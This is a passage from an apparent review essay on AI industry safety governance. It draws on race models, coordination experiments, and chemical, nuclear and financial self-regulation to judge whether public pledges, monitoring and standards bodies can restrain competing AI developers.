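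The models also differ in how much one company can reduce the danger alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the most capable firm, so a leader that slows to the threshold's pace removes all of it until its rival overtakes it. This is why a high hazard can end a race without any agreement. In the three-lab model, each lab creates a third of the danger, so one that slows down leaves the rest in place. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption fits a risk that appears only at the highest level of capability, while the three-lab model's assumption fits a risk that any lab's model could cause, such as a loss of control during development.

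Real companies fall between these extremes. They can delay a release within days, but they commit money to data centres and large training runs much further in advance. A company that discovers a breach after its rival has trained a much better model may be unable to respond in time, which puts it closer to the position of the three labs.

The ability to respond also explains why Fudenberg and Koh want internal capabilities to be visible, although Armstrong and colleagues found that such knowledge can increase danger. Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety level only once, so nobody can punish a leader for lowering it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that speeds up knows that its rival will see this and race as well.

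Greater visibility into rivals' progress should reduce danger when companies have agreed on a limit, can respond quickly to a breach, and consider a race dangerous enough to avoid. If they have no agreement, or would race anyway, they may only learn how close their rivals are. Confidential audits that report only breaches could still deter cheating, but if the companies started from unequal positions, the leader would also need to know when its rival had caught up.

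### Pledges backed by penalties

Penalties can also make companies keep their pledges. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies penalties that apply only to companies that have chosen to make a pledge. In its evolutionary model, companies tend to copy competitors that are doing well rather than calculate the best strategy in advance.

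In one model, pairs of companies race for a large prize. Safety precautions cost money and slow a company down. In the main example, a company that ignores them develops 1.5 times as fast, but it may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. If the probability of disaster is below about 33 percent, two companies that both take risks earn more than two that are both careful. Above about 78 percent, companies learn to be careful without any rule. Between these figures, they would earn more if both were careful, but they drift towards taking risks.

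If we ignore everything except the prize, the race in this middle range is a prisoner's dilemma when the probability of disaster is between 33 and 67 percent. From 67 to 78 percent, it is an assurance game in which taking risks is risk-dominant. A pledge might work without a penalty only in the assurance game.

Han and colleagues first consider a penalty on every company that ignores precautions. It makes companies safer when the probability of disaster is in the middle range, but a severe penalty that is easy to impose also stops them from taking risks when that probability is low. The alternative is a voluntary agreement in which two companies may promise each other to follow the precautions. If one breaks the promise, its partner or an outside institution slows it down. A company that refuses to promise faces no penalty.

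Across much of the middle range of risk, the most successful strategy is to promise to take precautions, keep the promise if the other company has made it too, and punish a partner that breaks it. Against a company that refuses to promise, this strategy skips the precautions, so refusing brings no advantage. At low risk, companies that openly refuse do best, and the agreement does not restrain them. Han and colleagues get similar results when an institution imposes the penalties.

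The penalty has to be effective. If punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some companies begin to promise caution and then ignore it. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the offender's public reputation instead, which would slow the punisher less but would work only if the agreement were published.

The warning about over-regulation is less convincing for the most serious AI risks, because a disaster in this model harms only the company that took the risk. Risk-taking can then look best for everyone even when the probability of disaster is 30 percent. If the disaster also harmed the public or competitors, caution would be better in a much wider range of cases, and the freedom to refuse the promise would be harder to defend. Companies also interact two at a time in the model, whereas a real agreement might have to survive one important competitor's refusal to join.

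### Rules that bind only one party

A safety rule can make a product less safe if it applies to the wrong party. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a use such as health care. Both can invest in safety, and they share the revenue from the finished product. The government can set a minimum level of safety for either or both.

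A simplified version of their argument shows how the rule backfires. Suppose each unit of safety adds 1 to revenue, which the two companies split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without a rule, each adds 0.25, so the product's safety level is 0.5. The model's builder receives 0.25 in revenue, pays 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

Now the government requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.4. The product already has a level of 0.5, but the rule lowers it to 0.4, because the builder can now add nothing and leave the specialist to reach the minimum alone. The builder then receives 0.2 and pays nothing, so it is slightly better off than before. The specialist also receives 0.2 and pays 0.16, which is still better than abandoning the product.

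A suitable pair of rules has the opposite effect. If the builder must add 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, each company receives 0.5, pays 0.25 and keeps 0.25, which is more than it earned without a rule. Neither would have invested this much alone, because the other would have received half of the benefit. Laufer and colleagues describe such rules as a commitment device, since each company can invest more once it knows the other must too. They prove that a weak rule on the specialist backfires across a broad class of cases with costs of this kind, but a rule on the builder alone does not.

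The builder and the specialist work on the same product, so the result does not directly apply to rival developers. It does apply to a safety framework that covers only finished products, because the teams or companies responsible for earlier stages could then leave the safety work to someone else. It also shows that a minimum set below current practice can do harm.

In Gan's model of two countries, a monthly limit on risk that applies only to the leading country reduces its probability of causing a catastrophe but raises the global probability if the other country keeps racing. The limit slows the leader mainly near the end of the takeoff period, when the follower can catch up at a dangerously high level of capability. Requiring minimum spending on safety and customer services spreads the delay more evenly and avoids much of this effect. A developer or government that has to act before its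 rivals agree should therefore consider when its rule will slow development as well as by how much.

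## Laboratory experiments on public and private messages

The closest laboratory test of public against private messages uses the *minimum-effort game*. Each player in a group picks an effort level from 1 to 7, and the lowest number picked determines how much the whole group benefits. In the standard version, a player earns 60 cents plus 20 cents times the group's lowest number, minus 10 cents times their own. If everyone picks 7, each earns $1.30. If everyone picks 1, each earns 70 cents. A player who picks 7 while somebody else picks 1 earns only 10 cents. Everyone picking the same number is an equilibrium, whichever number it is, so a group can get stuck at 1.

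Developers are in a similar position if one careless company can undo everyone else's precautions. In a pair, a player who expects the other to pick either 7 or 1 should pick 7 if the chance of a 7 is at least one half. In a group of eight, the chance that all seven others pick 7 must be at least one half, so if they choose independently, each must be at least about 91 percent likely to pick 7.

Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher (2009), in *Talking Ourselves to Efficiency*, had successive generations of players play this game and leave advice for the people who replaced them. In one treatment, newcomers read private advice from their own predecessor. In another, all newcomers received the same public advice. In a third, the experimenter also read the public advice aloud, so everyone could see that the others had heard it. Groups were most likely to reach the best outcome in the third treatment.

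A player who gets advice on a printed sheet may doubt that the other players have read theirs, or that they expect anyone to follow it. A safety framework on a company's website is more like the printed sheet, while a joint announcement in front of all the competitors is more like reading the advice aloud.

In *You better play 7*, Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2013) made a similar comparison with pairs of players. Participants played thirteen rounds with randomly chosen partners, and after a short learning phase they received outside advice to pick 7. In the weakest treatment, both players had the advice, but neither knew that the other had it. In the intermediate treatment, each also knew that the other had it. In the strongest, the experimenter read it aloud. All three treatments produced more efficient play than no advice. But the intermediate treatment led to successful coordination more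 often than reading the advice aloud did, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and Pinker (2014), in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, found an advantage for common knowledge in pairs. Participants chose between working alone for a guaranteed profit and working with a partner for a higher profit that they received only if the partner also chose to work together. They were more willing to take the risk when a loudspeaker had broadcast the payoffs than when a messenger had told both partners, or when each had learned of the payoffs separately. The message described the opportunity but did not recommend a choice, so it resembles a published test result more than a published promise.

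In the experiments, a shared message worked better than none. The results differ on whether people need full common knowledge or only need to know that the other person also has the message.

### Which recommendations people follow

A message also has to recommend something that people want to do if others do it. In *Credible assignments in coordination games*, Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio (1992) had an outside arbiter give players a non-binding recommendation of an equilibrium. Players readily followed it when the equilibria were equally good, but were less willing to when another equilibrium would have made everybody better off. A standards body could therefore expect companies to follow its choice between two equally sensible tests, but would have more trouble with a rule they all considered needlessly expensive.

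*Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game* extended this work to an assurance game. Most participants failed to reach the equilibrium with the higher payoffs when they had no recommendation, but most always reached it when they had one. Whether the recommendation was common knowledge or only "almost common knowledge" made no difference, which suggests that a rule can work without a perfect announcement. The results are also encouraging for public rules because the recommendation changed nobody's payoffs and carried no penalty.

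In *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (2005), Richard McAdams and Janice Nadler used a hawk-dove game to test whether law could work in this way. In this game, two players compete for something and do worst if neither gives way. Each wants to be aggressive if the other will yield, so the two equilibria favour different players. A message that highlighted one equilibrium made players more likely to reach it, even though nothing enforced the message and one player preferred the other equilibrium. The message had this effect even when a visibly random device chose it. A message from another participant had a significantly stronger effect than one chosen by the device only if the experimenters had selected that participant on merit.

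Their later paper, *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* (2008), put participants in a property dispute and told them what the law required. The rule influenced their behaviour only when the dispute contained an element of coordination. This fits the earlier point that a rule which changes only beliefs can help in the assurance game but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

Some recommendations have to stay private. For example, a confidential auditor might tell one developer to delay a model without telling its competitors why. *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010) studied a comparable arrangement in the game of Chicken, which has the same structure as hawk-dove. A third party gave the players private recommendations but publicly announced the probabilities it had used to draw them. Players typically followed the recommendations only if obeying was in each player's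 interest when the other obeyed, and if the recommendations offered higher payoffs than the equilibria the players could reach without them. So people can follow private instructions if the procedure behind them is public and they can see that it benefits them.

*Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria* shows that players may be reluctant to follow recommendations when they doubt that others will obey. Participants in a hawk-dove game received private recommendations that would have benefited them if both players had obeyed, but they were reluctant to follow some of them. When the experimenters replaced the opponents with robots that always obeyed, the participants obeyed too. They still obeyed in a further treatment where the robots' earnings went to human participants, so the change was not due to their caring less about a robot's earnings than a person's.

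An AI company can't be made to comply as reliably as a robot, but an outside check or a heavy penalty can make its compliance more predictable. The experiment suggests that this might help more than improving the recommendation itself.

### Private information does better than theory predicts

According to the theory of global games, small private errors about the payoffs can push players towards the risk-dominant choice. *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) examined this prediction with a game based on currency speculation. In groups of 15, each participant chose between a safe option with a fixed payoff and an attack that paid more only if enough others joined. A number, *Y*, determined both the reward for a successful attack and how many participants it needed. In some sessions everyone saw the true *Y*, while in others each participant saw a private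 estimate with a small error.

Participants behaved only slightly differently with public and private information. They usually attacked when *Y*, or their estimate of it, was above some cutoff. With public information, the cutoff was lower than the global-games solution, so participants attacked more often and came closer to the best outcome for the group. With private information, they were somewhat more hesitant but still coordinated.

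Attacking in the experiment corresponds to being cautious in the developers' game, since each is risky alone and rewarding when done together. Publicity had a modest advantage in the experiment. The results also count against the stronger claim that companies are bound to rush if their private estimates of the danger differ slightly.

A second experiment concerns the opposite worry, raised by Morris and Shin, that people rely too much on public information because others have seen it too. Cornand and Heinemann (2014), in *Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, gave participants one public and one private signal about an unknown number. Participants earned more the closer their choice was to both the number and their partner's choice. They gave the public signal more weight than they would have if they had cared only about accuracy,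 but less than equilibrium theory predicts. Their choices fitted a model in which people think only about two steps ahead.

This matters for the earlier threshold example, in which a crude public estimate raised the developers' average squared error from 1 to 4/3. The developers gave the estimate a weight of 1/3 because each expected the others to rely on it heavily. If each developer instead assumes its rivals are only trying to be accurate, and chooses its best response, the weight falls to 5/27, or about 0.19. The average squared error is then about 0.94, slightly lower than without the estimate.

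### When cheating pays

Messages work easily in coordination games because nobody wants to break an agreement that everyone else is keeping. A *public goods game* removes this advantage. Each player can contribute to a common fund that benefits the group, but gets back less than they put in. *Credible assignments can improve efficiency in laboratory public goods games* (2005) used a modified version in which groups of four played repeatedly and received a public, non-binding message stating what each player should contribute. Although every player saw the message, it was difficult to get them to follow an assignment in which everybody contributed equally and the group earned the most.

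Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, found that talking could help groups much more. Groups of eight divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource, such as a fishery. The return on the resource fell as the group put more into it, so each player was tempted to invest more than was good for the group. Some groups could talk face to face, some could pay a fee to fine other players, and some could do both. The table gives the average net return as a share of the highest possible, for the version of the game where players had more tokens.

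| What the group could do | Before fees and fines | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% |
| Fine one another without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once and adopt fines by choice | 93% | 90% |

Repeated discussion more than tripled the net return, although a strict reading of the prisoner's dilemma would suggest that talk is useless. Players could agree on a common rule, return to it when someone broke it, and criticise the offender in front of the others. Fines without discussion did badly because players, who had not agreed on what deserved a fine, spent much of their gains punishing each other. This supports Hadfield and Weingast's argument that people need a shared classification of wrongful conduct before they can enforce it well.

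The best result in the table needs some caution because it comes from a handful of groups that had chosen to adopt fines, and such groups may have been more cooperative to begin with. The experiment also did not compare public promises with private ones. It shows the value of a rule that group members made together, which is closer to a rule set by a joint standards body than to the frameworks that companies publish on their own.

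To enforce an agreement, players need to know what the others have done. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) varied what players could observe about each other's actions in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, while keeping the payoffs the same. Under perfect monitoring, players saw each other's past actions. Under public monitoring, both players saw the same signals of those actions, which were sometimes wrong. Under private monitoring, each player saw only their own signals, which were also sometimes wrong.

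Participants sustained cooperation in all three treatments. They adapted to unreliable signals by using more complicated strategies and being more lenient, so a single bad signal did not necessarily end cooperation.

A calculation shows why leniency helps. Suppose two developers both start out cautious and interact for ten periods, and each has an independent 10 percent chance per period of wrongly concluding that the other has cheated. If each abandons caution after one false alarm, the chance that both stay cautious throughout is only about 12 percent. If each waits for two false alarms in a row, the chance rises to about 85 percent, but a real cheat also gets an extra period before anyone responds.

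This result weakens the case for making everything public. Companies that learn about each other through customers, job applicants and rumours may still sustain some restraint, even if each hears something different. But the experiment tested private monitoring, not private judgement. Participants knew exactly which action counted as cooperation, whereas a developer does not know this if its rival keeps its criteria secret.

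### From volunteers to companies

Most of these experiments used students, who played for roughly what they could have earned in a part-time job. The experiments can still isolate the effect of publicity and disprove general claims. For example, if participants cooperate under private monitoring, then cooperation doesn't always require public information.

The effects in these experiments may not be the same size among AI companies, which have more at stake. A student who trusts the others and picks 7 in the minimum-effort game risks 60 cents, because picking 1 guarantees 70 cents and picking 7 pays only 10 cents if someone else picks 1. A company that delays a model may risk its lead in the market. Higher stakes could make managers think harder about what a rival's promise means, but they also increase the temptation to break a promise.

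Students also have little reason to doubt the experimenter, who gains nothing from misleading them, whereas the head of a rival company may gain a great deal from doing so. The evidence that people follow outside recommendations is therefore more relevant to an independent standards body than to a competitor's press release.

Companies also employ lawyers, strategists and economists, who might reason through more steps than Cornand and Heinemann's participants did. If so, companies could rely on public information as heavily as the theory predicts, and a bad public threshold could do the harm that those participants mostly avoided. The leaders of AI companies know one another and will meet again, so they have more ways to punish a broken promise than strangers in a laboratory do, but also more old grievances.

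### An experiment framed as a technology race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, from July 2026, puts participants in a situation more like the AI industry. The experimenters recruited adults through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each participant represented a company racing against another participant's company. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5.

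From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length of the race was nine rounds. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Unsafe choices also earned more in each round. But a winner who had made Unsafe choices could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the winner's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment.

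The table shows a participant's expected points over an average race when neither player changes their choice between rounds.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.0 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59.0 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59.0 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the opponent does, and both participants do slightly better if both choose Unsafe than if both choose Safe. At 60 percent, the payoffs form an assurance game. Safe is then the better choice only if a participant is at least about 68 percent sure that the opponent will also choose Safe, which is close to the two-thirds threshold in the developers' game. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, the threshold falls to 3 percent.

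But participants could change their choice from round to round. Against an opponent who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice was enough to win. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that one choice carried only a 10 percent chance of a setback and raised the expected score from 59 points to 99.4. Participants therefore had a strong incentive to cheat a little, even in the most dangerous treatment. However, because nobody knew which round would be the last, a participant who cheated early gave the opponent time to respond.

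The experimenters preregistered two main predictions, and the data supported neither. They expected participants to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. After the first round, participants chose it practically equally often, 56.4 percent of the time at the higher risk and 55.8 percent at the lower. The experimenters also expected participants' general attitude to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not.

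The researchers added the 10 percent treatment later, and its participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The averages and the test statistics both show more Unsafe choices at the lowest risk, although one figure caption in the paper gives the difference in the opposite direction. The mix of nationalities also differed between treatments. South Africans made up 69 percent of participants in the 10 percent treatment and 23 percent in the 60 percent treatment, and the difference in Unsafe choices was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for participants' backgrounds.

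The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis done after the experimenters' predictions had failed. If both participants had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step further behind raised a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was statistically significant in one of the two full models (*p* = 0.048) but not in the other (*p* = 0.113). The pattern also did not hold for participants who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, who were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. The experiment therefore gives some support to the fear that companies cut corners when they fall behind, but does not establish it.

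The evidence that participants copied each other is stronger. In the full models, a participant who had just chosen Safe had 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had chosen Unsafe. In the preregistered type of analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others from the start, the odds were about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The experimenters warn that neither analysis can establish that one player's choice caused the other's.

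Participants could see their opponent's choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk after every round, which made the setting more favourable to trust than the real industry in that respect. They still chose Unsafe more than half the time. The experiment had no treatment that hid this information, so its results cannot show whether seeing it made participants safer or more reckless.

The participants also could not make promises to each other, and the experiment did not test public commitments, private assurances or a common rule. The setback harmed only the person who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. The experimenters suggest adding transparency, commitments, monitoring or a coordinated slowdown in later work. One version could let both participants pledge before the first round to choose Safe, and vary whether the opponent sees the pledge and whether breaking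 it carries a penalty.

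## What chemical, nuclear and financial self-regulation shows

Three American industries have tried to regulate themselves for decades under commercial pressure, and they differ in what they made public and who enforced the rules. Chemical manufacturers published a code and let each company judge its own compliance. Nuclear operators kept their plants' safety ratings from the public but showed them to one another's chief executives. Securities firms must by law join a body that publishes its rules and many of the penalties it imposes.

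### Chemicals: a public code that nobody checked

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that favourable opinion of American chemical companies fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one company from another, so a careful company could do little on its own to improve its reputation. In 1989 the industry's main trade association created the Responsible Care programme and required every member to adopt it.

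The programme had ten public principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices across the codes. The codes required companies to have certain procedures but did not set how much they had to reduce pollution. A company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction" of waste by redesigning a production line or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. The association did not require outside verification. One of its board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

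King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that American factories report to a government register. Their data covered 3,606 factories and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each factory by how far its emissions were above or below the level they estimated to be normal for its size and line of business.

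Members' scores improved more slowly than those of non-members. For companies, the gap was 0.045 points a year, about a ninth of the standard deviation of annual changes. The industry's total emissions still fell by nearly half over the period, which the association could easily have presented as a success for its programme. In a separate analysis of total emissions, non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, while members' rate rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by directing public attention to the companies outside it.

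When King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies, the gap in scores was no longer statistically significant. This test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real effect. They are therefore cautious about saying that the programme slowed its members' progress, and more confident that it did not speed it up.

They also found that companies with higher emissions than their peers were more likely to belong. They estimated that an otherwise average company had about a 3 percent chance of being a member in 1990, and about a 5 percent chance if its emissions score was one standard deviation worse. But members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier relative to their peers than they were.

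If dirtier companies joined because they found pollution harder to reduce, the comparison would make the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to remove this bias in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* A company joins as a whole, so conditions at one of its plants can affect whether another plant belongs. For example, local political pressure might force Dow Chemical to clean up a New Jersey plant. Joining would then cost Dow less, but Dow would have no new reason to clean up its Louisiana plant. They used conditions at a company's other plants to predict each plant's membership, then tested whether predicted membership affected pollution.

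Their working paper, which covers 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, finds that membership did not reduce pollution per employee on average. Several versions of the analysis show a 7 to 9 percent increase in toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee. The 2013 published version, with 3,278 plants, estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent, enough to cancel nearly four years of the average decline of 4 percent a year. The method assumes that cleaning up one plant does not make it cheaper to clean up the company's others. The size of the effect depends on the details of the analysis, but neither version of the paper finds the average reduction that the code was supposed to bring.

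### Why a badge can attract poor performers

Companies can use membership of a safety programme to show outsiders that they take safety seriously. Those with poor records have more to gain from this, because campaigners, regulators and lawyers are more likely to pursue them. After an accident, they can cite their membership as evidence that they followed accepted practice. A more innocent reason for them to join is to learn easy improvements that better companies have already made.

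Suppose customers pay a company 10 more if it has a safety badge, and following the code that the badge stands for costs the company 6. A company that follows the code gains 4, while one that only claims to follow it gains 10. If customers learn that half of the badge holders are pretending, they might pay only 5 more. An honest company then loses 1, and a pretender still gains 5. Economists call this *adverse selection*, because the badge attracts the companies it was meant to exclude. An inspector who took the badge away from pretenders would restore its value to honest companies.

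Responsible Care did not unravel that far. King and Lenox found no sign that clean companies were leaving or that dirty ones were rushing to join. But AI companies' safety frameworks have the same weakness wherever outsiders can't tell whether a company follows its own framework.

The programme seems to have done better on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership made accidents less likely. In their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they put the losses from accidents in the American chemical industry at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. The difference may arise because companies follow a voluntary code when it helps them avoid their own losses. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while the neighbours bear most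 of the harm from pollution. Similarly, an unenforced AI code might do more to stop the theft of valuable models than to protect other people from their misuse.

*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* recounts that the programme made independent certification compulsory for all members in 2005. Andrew King wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with helping the programme achieve its promise. The two pollution studies can't show whether certification worked, because their data end in 1996 and 2001. Certification also concerns a company's management system, so a company could pass without polluting any less. More generally, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite some studies that found voluntary pollution programmes quite effective and others that found them useless or even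 harmful.

### Nuclear power: ratings for rivals' eyes only

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) is the best-known account of its success. The title refers to the risk the operators shared, because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public and the government against every reactor in the country. The Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, also requires all reactor owners to contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers.

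INPO sets common standards and sends teams that include staff from other operators to evaluate each plant. It gives the plant a rating but doesn't publish it. Rees describes a yearly meeting at which INPO's president showed the assembled chief executives each plant's rating. An executive whose plant ranked near the bottom had to face the people whose businesses it endangered, and everyone knew that the others had seen the ratings too. This made the ratings common knowledge among the people best placed to put pressure on him. Poor ratings could also raise a plant's premiums with the insurer that the operators jointly owned.

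According to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), when reviewers find a serious gap, INPO documents it and its causes, then works with the plant to make sure it is closing the gap. INPO also reports on accidents and near misses so that other plants can avoid similar ones.

Confidentiality makes this kind of learning easier. A manager who expects an inspector's findings to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit has a reason to hide problems. Fear of reprisals can also keep workers from reporting them. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 national commission report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, cites a survey taken shortly before the rig exploded. In it, 46 percent of drilling crew members thought that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

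The same chapter shows how a published figure can mislead. BP, which operated the well, reported in 2009 that injuries and spills had fallen by about 75 percent in ten years. During that decade it had a refinery explosion that killed 15 people and the worst recorded spill on Alaska's North Slope. Government investigators of the explosion found that BP's managers measured and rewarded *personal safety*, which concerns slips and sprains, but neglected *process safety*, which prevents explosions. An AI company could similarly publish a falling rate of harmful answers while neglecting the risk that someone steals its most capable model.

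INPO also had a regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO twice showed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC. The NRC then did its own inspection, and in one case ordered the plant to shut down. An operator could rely on confidentiality only while it was willing to correct its problems.

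Peer pressure sometimes failed. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's managers for years, but they had not changed enough.

Nuclear operators also competed less than companies in most industries, because there were few of them and government regulation of electricity limited competition. An operator that taught another how to prevent a valve failure was unlikely to lose customers. An AI company that explains how it fixed a dangerous flaw, by contrast, may help a rival release a better product sooner.

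The evidence for INPO's success is weaker than its reputation suggests. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries almost all companies usually join such a programme at the same time, which leaves researchers with no comparison group. The government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Rees's account is detailed but covers only one case.

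The case counts against the view that everything must be public, because rival executives, the insurer and, when necessary, the regulator could use the ratings without the public seeing them. But it doesn't show that secrecy works wherever a regulator exists. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where nuclear governance encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge" while formally complying with the rules.

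William Reilly, co-chair of the oil spill commission, proposed a body like INPO for offshore drilling, "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). The commission later concluded that the oil industry would not reduce its risks enough without effective government oversight, but that oversight alone would not be enough either.

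### Finance: a regulator that firms cannot leave

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) has been named as the model for the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have planned. It is a private, non-profit organisation that oversees more than 3,000 American securities firms. The firms fund it and have seats on its board, but public members outnumber industry members.

FINRA's members can't escape enforcement by resigning. Under the Securities Exchange Act, a firm that trades securities for the public must, with few exceptions, belong to a registered association, which in practice means FINRA. A firm that leaves therefore generally has to give up its business with the public, whereas a chemical company that left its trade association lost only a membership credential.

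FINRA writes rules on matters such as how brokers treat customers, and submits them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator. The SEC publishes them for comment and must approve most of them before they take effect. FINRA examines firms regularly and can demand documents and testimony. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and can bar an individual from working for any member. A firm can appeal a decision within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

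FINRA publishes its rules, its disciplinary decisions and guidelines on the usual penalties for different offences. Anyone can look up a broker's record in its free database, BrokerCheck. A firm can therefore roughly predict the penalty for a breach, and its customers can see whether it has been punished before.

Critics doubt that an organisation funded by the industry will be tough on it. Their best-known example is Bernard Madoff, whose brokerage firm FINRA and its predecessor supervised for decades before his fraud collapsed in 2008. FINRA replied that he ran the fraud through an investment-advice business that it had no authority to inspect. The SEC did have that authority and still missed the fraud, so the case also shows the risk of gaps between regulators.

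Critics also object that FINRA uses government-like powers without being part of the government. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred it from expelling Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought it was probably unconstitutional for a private body to put a firm out of business without prior government review. An AI standards body with similar powers would face the same constitutional question.

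Companies could refuse to join an AI body that had no law behind it, or could leave when it ruled against them. Expulsion would also be a much less useful threat than it is for FINRA, which can expel one of its thousands of firms and carry on as before. A body with only a handful of leading developers would lose its influence over any company it expelled, and that company might be the one that most needed supervision.

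### Which of Ostrom's conditions AI developers meet

Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist whose laboratory work on discussion and fines appeared earlier, also studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she proposed eight *design principles* that long-lasting arrangements tend to share. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 studies evaluating these principles and coded 77 individual cases.

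The second column of the table gives the share of cases that succeeded when a condition was present and when it was absent, calculated from Cox and colleagues' counts. The other columns are rough judgements of how the conditions apply to the three industries and to AI developers in autumn 2026. Cox and colleagues split three of the principles in two. The table leaves out the physical boundary of the resource, which has no clear equivalent here.

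| Condition | Success with / without it | Chemicals before certification | Nuclear | Finance | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is clear who belongs | 79% / 8% | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Rules suit local conditions | 80% / 0% | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Unclear |
| Members' benefits match their contributions | 92% / 10% | No | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Those affected can help change the rules | 74% / 27% | Companies only | Companies only | Partly | Companies only |
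| Someone monitors behaviour | 76% / 14% | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Monitors answer to the users | 96% / 20% | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Penalties rise with the offence | 65% / 25% | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Members can settle disputes cheaply | 76% / 25% | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Government lets members organise | 68% / 30% | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Local bodies fit within larger ones | 68% / 36% | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |

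These percentages do not show how much each condition contributes to success. Some are based on very few cases, such as the five in which the rules did not suit local conditions. Cause and effect can also run the other way. Cox and colleagues describe a study of 95 Indian forests that found guarded forests in worse condition, probably because villagers hired guards when a forest was already in decline. A company might likewise invite outside auditors only after a scandal, so simply comparing audited and unaudited companies would make audits look harmful.

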